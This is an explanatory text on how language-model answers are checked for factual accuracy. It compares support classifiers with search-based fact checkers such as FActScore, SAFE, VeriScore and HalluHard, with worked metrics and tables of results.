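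A supported answer is much more likely to be true when experts have vetted the evidence. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues, 2024) studies answers based on a legal database of statutes, regulations, case law and texts by legal experts. Many legal claims are true because of what such documents contain. If a statute in force sets a two-year limit for bringing a case, that is the limit, unless another rule or a court decision changes it. The evidence can still be out of date or incomplete.

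The labels can still be wrong. Trautmann and colleagues took answers that legal professionals had checked and used GPT-4o to make subtle changes that the documents didn't support. The best method for distinguishing the original answers from the altered ones reached an average F1 of 0.80 across grounded and ungrounded answers.

Training a model to quote good sources may also make it more truthful in general. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to quote from high-quality text such as Wikipedia. The training rewarded only quoting, but the model also gave more truthful answers on TruthfulQA. Some of the gain may come from caution, since the model's answers became slightly less informative and it seemed more likely to decline to answer.

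If the labels are right, a pass shows that the evidence supports each claim when read by itself, whatever the quality of the evidence. In the bridge example, it shows that the bridge opened in 1911 according to the leaflet, although it actually opened in 1912. If the labels might be wrong, a pass shows only that a particular classifier, with a particular text and threshold, accepted every claim it checked. A developer who marks such an answer "verified" therefore claims more than the check can show. The label "checked against the leaflet" would be accurate.

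## How retrieval-based fact checking works

A chatbot that answers from memory supplies no leaflet, so anyone who wants to check the answer has to find evidence first. Retrieval-based fact checking automates that search. Most systems go through some version of these steps:

1. Split the answer into claims and rewrite each one so that it stands alone.
2. Drop claims that nobody could check.
3. Write a search query for each remaining claim.
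4. Collect the results and select the most useful passages.
5. Judge whether those passages support the claim.
6. If the evidence is too thin to decide, write another query and search again.

Suppose the claim is that the village bridge closed to lorries in 1987. The first search might find a page on the bridge's history that mentions a weight limit but gives no date. A second search for the weight limit might then find a council notice from 1987. The wording of the query probably matters too, because including "1987" favours pages with that year, even those that repeat a mistake, while "when did the bridge close to lorries" doesn't favour any particular answer.

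A support classifier judges the passages, so the errors described earlier still occur, and the search adds more. In the earlier example, 10% of a model's claims were unsupported, and the classifier flagged 16.6% of all claims, with 40% of the flags correct. Suppose those 10% are the model's false claims, and the search also misses the evidence for a fifth of the true ones. The classifier would then flag 26.7% of all claims, and only 25% of the flags would be on false claims.

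### FActScore and Wikipedia

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. For an answer y that contains the set of atomic claims A, the score is

f(y) = (number of claims in A that the knowledge source supports) / (number of claims in A)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers, so refusals don't count against it. The measure assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions reasonably well. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions.

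Freelancers first labelled the claims by hand, using English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searched the web before answering, 71.5%. These scores count claims unrelated to the prompt as failures. About 16% of Perplexity's claims were irrelevant, often because it had copied search results about something else. Wikipedia supported about 85% of its relevant claims.

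Min and colleagues then automated the check. Their program retrieves passages from Wikipedia and prompts a language model to label each claim true or false. When ChatGPT checked InstructGPT's claims without passages, the score was 82.1%, nearly twice the score from human annotators. With passages, it fell to 47.6%. Most of the remaining errors were unsupported claims that ChatGPT labeled true.

A second judge, built on a much smaller Llama model, was worse at labelling individual claims. Its overall scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were still within 1.4 points of the human scores, because it wrongly accepted about as many claims as it wrongly rejected. But its score for Perplexity was 9.9 points too low, so its accuracy on the first two systems did not carry over to the third.

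### SAFE and repeated web searches

Many subjects have no Wikipedia page. Google DeepMind's Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), released in 2024, uses Google Search instead. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes how SAFE checks a claim. A language model writes a query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. The model sees only snippets, the short extracts on a results page, not the full web pages.

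Searching the whole web instead of just Wikipedia may make little difference when Wikipedia covers the topic well. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with a search of Wikipedia to save money. Its counts of supported claims per answer had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, and its counts of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82. A high correlation doesn't show that the counts were the same, since one method could consistently find more unsupported claims than the other.

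### Recall and F1 at K

FActScore measures only precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, so a model could score 100% by stating one safe fact. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she became queen. They also found that Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two open models of the same size, both scored about 40%, although Vicuna's biographies averaged 46 claims and Alpaca's averaged 17.

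SAFE's developers therefore added a measure of recall, which rewards an answer for including enough supported facts. Nobody can list every fact that a good answer might contain, so they used a target number, K. If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, then

precision P = S / (S + N)

recall R = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1 at K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

An answer with 40 supported claims and 10 unsupported claims has a precision of 40/50 = 0.80. With K = 64, its recall is 40/64 = 0.625, and its score is 2 × 0.80 × 0.625 / 1.425, or about 0.70. The table compares this answer with others.

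| Supported | Unsupported | K | Precision | Recall | F1 at K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0 | 64 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 45 | 15 | 64 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 10 | 178 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The answer with only two claims no longer scores well, but the third answer beats the first by adding ten claims, half of them unsupported. When S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (S + N + K), and an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.70, a model gains by adding any claim with a better than 35% chance of being supported, so this measure can reward guessing.

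The choice of K also affects the score. *HalluLens* (2025) explains that SAFE's developers based recall on the length of answer that people prefer, and gives scores for K = 64 and K = 178. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with K = 64 because its answers contained fewer supported facts.

### SAFE and the human annotators

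SAFE's developers claimed that language models can check facts at a "superhuman" level. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. It cost about a twentieth as much as the annotators.

If the sample is typical, SAFE was right and the annotators wrong on about 21% of all claims, and SAFE was wrong on about 7%. SAFE's accuracy is therefore at most 93%, and the annotators' at most 79%. The real figures could be lower because the review, like the recheck at TREC, covered only disagreements.

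Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who often criticises claims of this kind, objected that "superhuman" seemed to mean better than an underpaid crowd worker rather than a real fact-checker. He compared the claim to calling chess software from 1985 superhuman. ForkLog quotes him as saying that he had given the paper only "a quick read" and couldn't work out much about the annotators.

The Decoder reports that the human labels came from an earlier dataset, which Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) identify in *VERISCORE* as the FActScore biographies. The annotators were therefore the freelancers whom Min and colleagues hired for $15 to $25 an hour. It is debatable whether they were underpaid, but Min and colleagues don't describe them as professional fact-checkers, so Marcus's main objection stands.

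The freelancers and SAFE also used different evidence. The freelancers had to label a claim unsupported if they couldn't find it on Wikipedia, whereas SAFE could search the whole web. If a claim was true but missing from Wikipedia, both could have followed their instructions correctly and still disagreed. This may also explain why two freelancers who labelled the same claims agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the system. With an error rate of at least 21%, such high agreement would be unlikely unless they shared a source of error. Some of SAFE's advantage may therefore come from access to more evidence rather than better judgement.

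OpenAI validated a later grader, which had web access, in a similar way. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people agreed with this grader on 75% of claims. After inspecting the disagreements by hand, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to correctly find more errors than people did. The system card doesn't mention a check of the claims on which people and the grader agreed.

### VeriScore and claims that can be checked

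FActScore and SAFE both start by splitting an entire answer into claims. This works for biographies, which consist mostly of facts, but other answers include advice, examples and opinions. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted claims such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". It also split one description of a museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". This overlap gives one fact too much weight. SAFE later removes irrelevant claims, but they found that this step sometimes removed checkable ones too.

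VeriScore, Song and colleagues' own measure, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The model that extracts the claims reads each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace "he" with a name without a separate rewriting step. Three annotators compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements. Song and colleagues left out SAFE's removal step to save time and money, so the comparison probably makes SAFE look somewhat worse than it is.

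VeriScore then uses each claim as a search query, collects up to ten results, and has a language model judge the claim from their titles and snippets. Unlike SAFE, it searches only once per claim. Its score is F1 at K, where K is the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers for each kind of task. A model's score therefore depends partly on how many claims the other models make.

Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims from the search results alone.

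| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 3% |
| Inconclusive because the results don't settle part of the claim | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive because the results conflict | 7 | 2% |

VeriScore combines every label except "supported" into "unsupported". Search results contradicted only nine of the 144 claims in that group, so an "unsupported" label from VeriScore usually means the search results were inconclusive.

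Complex claims are especially hard to settle, such as the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation, but a snippet is unlikely to establish that one solidified the other. Song and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell whether such an unsupported claim is a hallucination. A model that explains causes and consequences may therefore get a lower score than an equally accurate one that lists names and dates.

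*VeriFastScore* (2025) builds a faster measure from VeriScore, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure. The 2026 study sets K to the median number of supported claims instead of the median number of all claims, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

### Graders that read the whole document

Search snippets often leave out the passage that matters, which may be in a table, a footnote or the middle of a long PDF. Newer graders can open the pages they find. For one test in the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's o3 model listed the relevant claims in an answer. Other copies of o3 then used a browser to check the claims in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure.

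HalluHard, the benchmark from Fan and colleagues, goes further by checking whether the sources an answer cites support its claims. It has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The model being tested answers each question and two follow-ups, and must cite a source for every factual claim. Except for programming, the grader works as follows:

1. A language model extracts claims that come with a citation.
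2. It searches for the source and decides after each search whether it has enough evidence. It can search up to five times and gets five results each time.
3. After each search, it usually opens up to two web pages and one PDF.
4. It divides the documents into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, about 1,500 words in total.
5. It judges whether the source exists as cited and whether it fully supports the claim.
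6. If it can't decide, it passes the claim to a model that can search the web more freely.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either part of the judgement. In one example, an answer cites a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and states that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". But according to the paper, the questions must have answers that don't change over time. A grader that checked only whether the paper existed would have passed the claim.

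Fan and colleagues compared three graders with two postgraduate students on about 120 claims from ten answers. On whether the source supported the claim, their grader agreed with the students' shared labels 87.9% of the time, while a general OpenAI model with web search agreed 84.9% of the time and SAFE 81.8%. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of claims. The lead over SAFE is about seven claims, all from answers about research papers, so it is only weak evidence that reading full documents helps. Their grader cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model.

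The table shows results for two models from late 2025. The last two columns cover only the questions about research papers.

| Model | Hallucination rate, all four subjects | Source missing or wrongly cited | Source doesn't fully support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
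| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with web search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Web search nearly eliminated missing sources, but the models still often added details that their sources didn't support. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. Both companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

These rates include true claims that failed because the citation had the wrong year or the source supported only part of the claim. The questions are also much harder than in earlier tests. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models could reach an error rate of about 1% on LongFact, the question set released with SAFE, even without web search. On HalluHard, GPT-5 with reasoning but without search had a rate of 64.8%.

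HalluHard's grader checks a random sample of five claims from each answer, instead of using F1 at K, to keep long and short answers comparable. This removes the reward for padding, but a model could still score well by making only a few safe claims.

### What can go wrong in the search

A search may find nothing about a true claim, more often when the subject is obscure, so a model may lose points for correct answers about little-known people. A programming answer may also use a function that exists only in the code the model has just written, which a web search would not find. Fan and colleagues therefore have their grader read the whole programming answer instead of searching for each function separately.

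A search may also miss evidence because it covers the wrong pages. A freelancer working for Min and colleagues marked the claim that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul* as unsupported. Arbore's Wikipedia page didn't mention this, but the page about *Românul* did. When Min and colleagues re-examined 30 claims labelled unsupported, they found three labelling errors, and this one was typical.

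An irrelevant page can cause the opposite mistake if the judge accepts it as evidence. Fan and colleagues warn that a vaguely worded snippet may seem to confirm a false claim. In the annotation study by Song and colleagues, about 36% of the top search results supported or contradicted the claim, compared with 13% of the last results, so reading further down the list adds mostly irrelevant text.

Shared names can lead a classifier to accept false claims and reject true ones. A search for the earlier claim "Dick Hanley died in 1970" could return the page about the wrong Dick Hanley, and the classifier could then pass the claim. A true claim about a little-known person can fail because every result is about a famous person with the same name. Adding an occupation or birth year to the query would help, if the answer gives it correctly.

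A false statement that many pages have copied is harder to detect. If local history websites all took the date 1911 from the leaflet, a search would find several pages that agree about when the bridge opened, but all of them would rely on one source. Min and colleagues found a similar problem in Wikipedia, where a sentence said that the film *Kick* had won Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for best new director. A table in Wikipedia listed only one, and the news article cited for the sentence didn't support it. Perplexity had repeated the error, and a checker that found only that sentence would have marked the claim as supported.

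VeriScore treats a claim as unsupported if the search results conflict, which would catch some of these errors. But the annotators found such conflicts for only seven of the 320 claims. Web pages may be consistent about most facts, or searching for a claim's exact wording may mostly return pages that support it.

Web pages can change after a model has written its answer. Suppose a model correctly writes in March that a bridge is closed to lorries, and the council reopens it in June. A grader that searches in September will find the news and mark the claim wrong. It can also mark a claim correct that was false in March but has since become true. Two models tested six months apart may therefore be graded against different evidence, even if their answers are identical. Saving the search results would let other researchers repeat the judgement. A fixed copy of Wikipedia would give every model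 the same evidence, but it would go out of date. *HalluLens* recommends live search for testing whether answers are correct now, and a fixed source for testing whether a model departs from what it learned in training.

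## Support classifiers and retrieval-based fact checking compared

A support classifier and a retrieval-based fact checker can give the same claim opposite labels without either making a mistake, because they compare the claim with different texts. The table shows both checks applied to the answer about the village bridge. The search results are invented, and both checkers interpret their evidence correctly.

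| Claim | Truth | Label from the leaflet | What a search finds | Label from the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge crosses the river | True | Unsupported | A flood-warning page that names the river under the bridge | Supported |
| The bridge opened in 1911 | False | Supported | The parish records, which give 1912 | Contradicted |
| The bridge closed to lorries in 1987 | True | Supported | A council notice from 1987 | Supported |
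| The bridge is now closed to all traffic | False | Unsupported | This month's timetable for a bus that crosses the bridge | Contradicted |

The two checks label the claim about the river differently because the leaflet doesn't mention the river, and the claim about 1911 differently because the leaflet is wrong. Both reject the claim about all traffic, the support classifier because the leaflet doesn't establish it and the fact checker because the timetable shows it is false.

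The search labels match the truth on all four claims only because the search found good pages. Suppose it had found two history websites that copied the year 1911 from the leaflet, and an undated news report that the bridge was closed to all traffic for repairs. The checker could then pass both false claims, and its labels would match the truth on two of the four claims, the same as the leaflet's labels.

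Which label matters depends on what the user wanted. A user who asked for a summary of the leaflet needs to know that the leaflet doesn't mention a river, even though the bridge does cross one. If the user is writing a history of the village, they need the date from the parish records.

| | Support classifier | Retrieval-based fact checking |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes in | A claim and a given text | A claim and something to search, such as the web |
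| What a pass means | The given text supports the claim | The evidence that the search found supports the claim |
| What a failure means | The text contradicts the claim or doesn't establish all of it | The claim is false, the evidence is inconclusive, or the search missed the evidence |
| Typical errors | Accepting a wrong detail in copied wording, rejecting a fair paraphrase, missing facts that are spread over several passages | The same errors, plus irrelevant pages, pages about a namesake, copied mistakes and pages from the wrong date |
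| Cost | From about five cents to nine dollars per thousand claims, in the estimates by Do Rosario and Atef | A similar cost for judging, plus the cost of writing queries, searching and reading pages |
| Speed | Often one model call per claim; small classifiers can filter answers live | Slower, since one claim can need several searches and model calls |
| Can someone repeat it later? | Yes, with the same text, model version and settings | Only with saved search results as well |

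A search run after someone made a claim can also find pages published since then, including a fact-checker's verdict on the claim. *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes a checker that discards everything published after the claim. It reached 76.4% accuracy on claims from AVeriTeC, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4o with web search. GPT-4o had no date limit and often retrieved the articles that the dataset's labels came from, so its score partly measures how well it finds existing verdicts.

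### How search changed a model's verdicts on news reports

Searching for evidence can also introduce errors. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o write 47 news reports from prompts with deliberate mistakes, such as the wrong date for a tennis final. They extracted 697 claims by hand and used their own web searches to determine which were true. GPT-4o then judged each claim twice, first from memory and then with up to five results from a Google search with the claim as the query.

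| GPT-4o's assessment | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with no fault in any reasoning given | 344 (49%) | 482 (69%) |
| Right, but with faulty reasoning | 5 (0.7%) | 11 (1.6%) |
| Wrong | 33 (4.7%) | 92 (13%) |
| No assessment | 315 (45%) | 112 (16%) |

With search, GPT-4o left far fewer claims unassessed but made nearly three times as many wrong assessments. Part of the increase comes from assessing more claims, and many of the additional claims were probably harder. But its error rate on the claims it assessed also rose, from 9% to 16%.

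Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 errors to irrelevant search results, 10 to searches that returned nothing and 27 to faulty reasoning, so about seven in ten errors began with the search. When a search returned nothing, GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of 114 claims, and 64 of those verdicts were right. The researchers suspect that the model treated an empty list of results as evidence that the claim was false. That assumption works well in this collection, where 76% of the claims were false, but it would lead to wrong verdicts on true claims about obscure events.

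The high share of false claims also makes search look more useful than it might be where fewer claims are false. With search, GPT-4o correctly assessed 70% of false claims with sound reasoning, up from 38% without it, but only 67% of true claims, down from 87%. If 90% of the claims had been true, as in many ordinary answers, search would have lowered the overall share from about 82% to about 67% at the same rates.

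GPT-4o had no evidence in the first condition, so this experiment compares search with the model's memory, not with a support classifier. The experiment also used a 2024 model, one query per claim and short extracts instead of full pages. A checker that could rewrite its query and open the pages would probably make fewer of these errors.

The benefit of search also varies between models. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), GPT models with web search judged political claims much better than the same models without it, while Gemini models with search did worse than their standard versions. Curated summaries raised the F1 score by 0.24 for GPT-4o mini with search and 0.16 for GPT-4o with search, which suggests that these models often failed to find or use the right evidence by themselves. Without the summaries, GPT-4o with search cited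 the original article by PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, in 46% of its verdicts, so it may do worse on claims that nobody has checked yet.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested source selection more directly. Their benchmark has 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Human annotators had an average of nine candidate web pages per claim, all from a list of approved sites, and used only 667 of the 10,011 distinct pages as evidence. When six language models had to select the source instead of reading a given passage, the gap between the best and worst tripled. Comparing models only as support classifiers may therefore understate how much they differ as fact checkers.

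### Different checkers with the same evidence

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) removed searching, so any difference in results had to come from judging. They prepared a packet of passages, usually eight, for each of 300 claims from AVeriTeC. Each packet combined answers that AVeriTeC's annotators had written from web sources with passages written for other claims. Every checker read the same packet and could label the claim supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or subject to conflicting evidence.

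The researchers compared three ways of spending more computation on a claim. The first was a larger model, and the second was to ask the same model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and take the majority verdict. The third was a procedure they call a Tribunal:

1. Two model roles quote passages that support or refute the claim.
2. A program checks that each quotation is genuine.
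3. An auditor model judges what each quotation establishes, without knowing what the first two roles said it showed.
4. The program derives a verdict from the quotations that pass, or abstains if none do.

In the table, a decided claim is one the checker labelled supported, refuted or conflicting. Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron are families of open models, and 9B means nine billion parameters.

| Checker | Correct, out of 300 | Decided claims | Share of decided claims that were right | Seconds per claim |
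|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% | 46 |
| Qwen 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% | 123 |
| Gemma 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% | 59 |
| Nemotron 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% | 18 |
| Qwen 9B, majority of five | 196 | 212 | 77% | 192 |
| Tribunal with Qwen 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% | 111 |

The larger models got fewer claims right mainly because they more often answered that there wasn't enough information. For example, one claim named two men who were jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage described the crime and the sentence but called the men only "the pair". Qwen 9B accepted the claim, as the annotators had, while Qwen 27B answered that there wasn't enough information because the names were missing. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger model was arguably following it more closely.

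These results don't show that larger models are worse judges in general. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt with the 9B model, and they ran compressed versions of all the models with reasoning switched off.

Even when given the annotators' evidence, Qwen 9B, the best method in the table, got 104 of the 300 claims wrong. Better search alone would not remove those errors. Many were on the 90 claims for which the evidence was insufficient or conflicting, but Qwen 9B also mislabeled about 30% of the claims whose correct label was supported or refuted.

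An earlier experiment by the same team gives a rough idea of how much searching adds. Qwen 9B used web pages that a program had retrieved from an archive to judge 200 other AVeriTeC claims.

| Correct label | Right with retrieved pages | Right with prepared packets |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 22 of 38 (58%) | 72 of 105 (69%) |
| Refuted | 60 of 126 (48%) | 74 of 105 (70%) |

Failed searches can't be the only cause of the gap. The packets contained short answers written by annotators, which are easier to read than web pages, and the two experiments used different claims. On the first 100 of the earlier claims, another search and a second verdict left the number of correct verdicts at 50. Changing only the order of the passages changed whether the verdict was right on ten of those claims. Making a verdict repeatable therefore requires saving the search results and keeping them in the same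 order.

The researchers also tested the checkers with the relevant evidence missing. Each packet contained only passages written for other claims, as if a search had returned the wrong pages. Qwen 9B still gave verdicts on 43 of the 300 claims and Qwen 27B on 21. The Tribunal, which must quote a passage for every verdict, gave 38. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, it accepted a passage about a prank website called React 365 as proof that the claim was false.

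Qwen 9B's verdicts matched the correct label in 63% of these cases, so they weren't all arbitrary. Some of the passages may have been relevant by chance, or the model may have used information learned in training. A verdict can still be accompanied by a genuine quotation that isn't about the claim.

### Whether models keep their rank from one test to another

The FACTS suite can help show whether a model that stays close to a given document is also good at answering questions with a search engine or from memory, because Cheng and colleagues gave its four tests to the same 15 models. FACTS Grounding supplies a document, FACTS Search provides a search tool, FACTS Parametric requires the model to answer from memory, and the fourth test uses images. The suite tests models that answer questions, not the classifiers that check answers, so it can't show which kind of check is more accurate.

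The table shows where some of the models ranked in each test.

| Model | Grounding | Search | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1st | 13th | 2nd |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2nd | 15th | 9th |
| GPT-5 | 3rd | 2nd | 5th |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4th | 1st | 1st |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5th | 6th | 10th |
| o3 | 14th | 4th | 4th |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from −1 for reversed to 1 for identical. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

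ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For grounding and search, the squared rank differences add up to 538, so ρ = 1 − 3,228/3,360, or about 0.04. On these scores, a model's rank on grounding is almost no help in predicting its rank on search. The correlation is 0.28 between grounding and memory, and 0.23 between search and memory.

These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 15 models. The 95% interval for the correlation between grounding and search runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is possible. Errors by the judge models could also hide a relationship, particularly on grounding, where the judges reject many grounded answers. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, a company that wants a model for answering open questions shouldn't choose by grounding score alone.

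### Which check suits which task

For private documents, such as a contract or a patient's notes, a support classifier is usually the right choice. The web is unlikely to contain the evidence, and a search query that includes the claim could reveal confidential information. If the evidence is in a large private archive, the checker can search that archive instead of the web. This combines retrieval with control over the sources.

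Summaries also need a support check, because a summary should report what its source contains. Checking a summary by web search could miss a true fact that was added to the source's content, and could count it as an error when the summary accurately repeats the source's mistake. A search is useful only if the reader also wants to know whether the source is right.

Open questions come without a document, so the checker has to search for evidence. An average score may overstate the checker's accuracy on the claims that matter most. All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, and only a quarter of the claims were direct answers. For example, a checker could correctly pass several details about how to call an ambulance in Japan but miss the false claim that people normally have to pay for one.

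Checking claims about recent events requires a search and a date. Answers to 46% of the questions in that benchmark can change over time, so its labels apply to a stated date, which the models receive with the claim. Even a dated search may find nothing about a very recent or local event. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o without search failed to give a correct and well-reasoned assessment of 80% of the claims from local news and 39% of those from national and international news. They recommend involving people when no source exists yet, but human checking is expensive. It cost Niwa and colleagues about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $85 for an average answer in their collection.

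Disputed matters are difficult for both checks. A support classifier given one side's document will pass that side's claims. A search may find both sides, but the checker then has to recognise the conflict. In the fixed-evidence experiment, Qwen 9B correctly labelled seven of the 45 claims with conflicting evidence, and the three larger models correctly labelled at most one each. Checking attributed claims, such as "the council's engineers consider the bridge safe", against the named source for each side is probably better, because the answer can then present the disagreement without the checker having to settle it.

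### Running both checks

One way to combine the checks is to start with the given document and search only when it leaves doubt. Vinod and Erk (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking*, describe a system of this kind for scientific claims:

1. A language model splits the claim into facts of at most 25 words.
2. A version of MiniCheck scores each fact against the most relevant extract from the document.
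3. A score of at least 0.80 counts as supported, and a score of at most 0.25 counts as refuted.
4. For scores in between, the system searches approved sources such as the World Health Organization, adds what it finds to the extract and scores the fact again.
5. A language model combines the results into a verdict. If the web evidence conflicts with the document, the system is meant to answer that there isn't enough information.

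The bridge claims show a weakness in this order. With the invented scores from earlier, the system would search for evidence on the river (0.62), the lorries (0.76) and the closure to all traffic (0.35), but not on 1911 (0.97). The one claim that the leaflet gets wrong would therefore pass unchecked, and the rule about conflicting evidence wouldn't help because the system would not have looked for any.

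The lower threshold is also risky because a low MiniCheck score doesn't distinguish contradiction from missing support, and the system treats both as refuted.

On 300 biomedical claims, the full system reached an F1 score of 66.7%, compared with 62.0% without the search. Vinod and Erk give no confidence interval for the difference, and with so few claims, chance could explain much of it. GPT-5 Mini with ordinary web search scored 65.8%, so the more elaborate system had little advantage over it. The labels record whether a scientific abstract entails or contradicts each claim. The gain therefore suggests that outside evidence can help a checker interpret an abstract, but not that the combination is better at finding false claims in documents that are themselves wrong.

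Commercial checkers also combine support classification with retrieval, though their benchmark scores may not test the combination. GauntletScore normally searches the web and public records and weights sources by type. Hobbs and Hinson switched this off for LLM-AggreFact, so GauntletScore's result there doesn't show whether searching helps.

Another approach is to run both checks on every claim and report the labels separately. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) does this for chatbots' claims. It measures whether the cited sources support each claim, and has GPT-4o-mini rate the claim's factuality from 1 to 5 using web search. Among Claude Sonnet 4's claims, those supported by its search results had an average rating of only 2.94. This could mean that many supported claims were doubtful, or that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, tended to give ratings in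 the middle of the scale.

Separate labels also help a developer find the source of a problem, which a single combined verdict would hide. If the leaflet supports a claim but the search results contradict it, as with 1911, the leaflet may be wrong. If the search results support a claim but the leaflet doesn't, as with the river, the model probably added it from memory.

A stricter system could require a claim to pass both checks. Suppose the support classifier passes 89% of supported claims and 33% of unsupported ones, and the search check passes 78% of true claims and 33% of false ones, because it uses a similar classifier and its search misses some evidence. If their errors are independent, the combined system would pass only 11% of claims that are both false and unsupported, but it would also reject 31% of claims that are both true and supported.

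The errors are unlikely to be independent if the same model judges both times. In the fixed-evidence experiment, replacing Qwen 9B's verdict with the Tribunal's whenever the Tribunal reached one raised the number of correct verdicts from 186 to 195. Asking Qwen 9B five times gave 196 correct verdicts at a similar cost. When the judge and the Tribunal were both wrong, they usually gave the same wrong answer.

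A second judge from another company may still make errors similar to the first's. Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B made more similar errors than Qwen 27B and Qwen 9B did. Before relying on a second judge, a developer should therefore test both on the same labelled claims and compare which claims each gets wrong.
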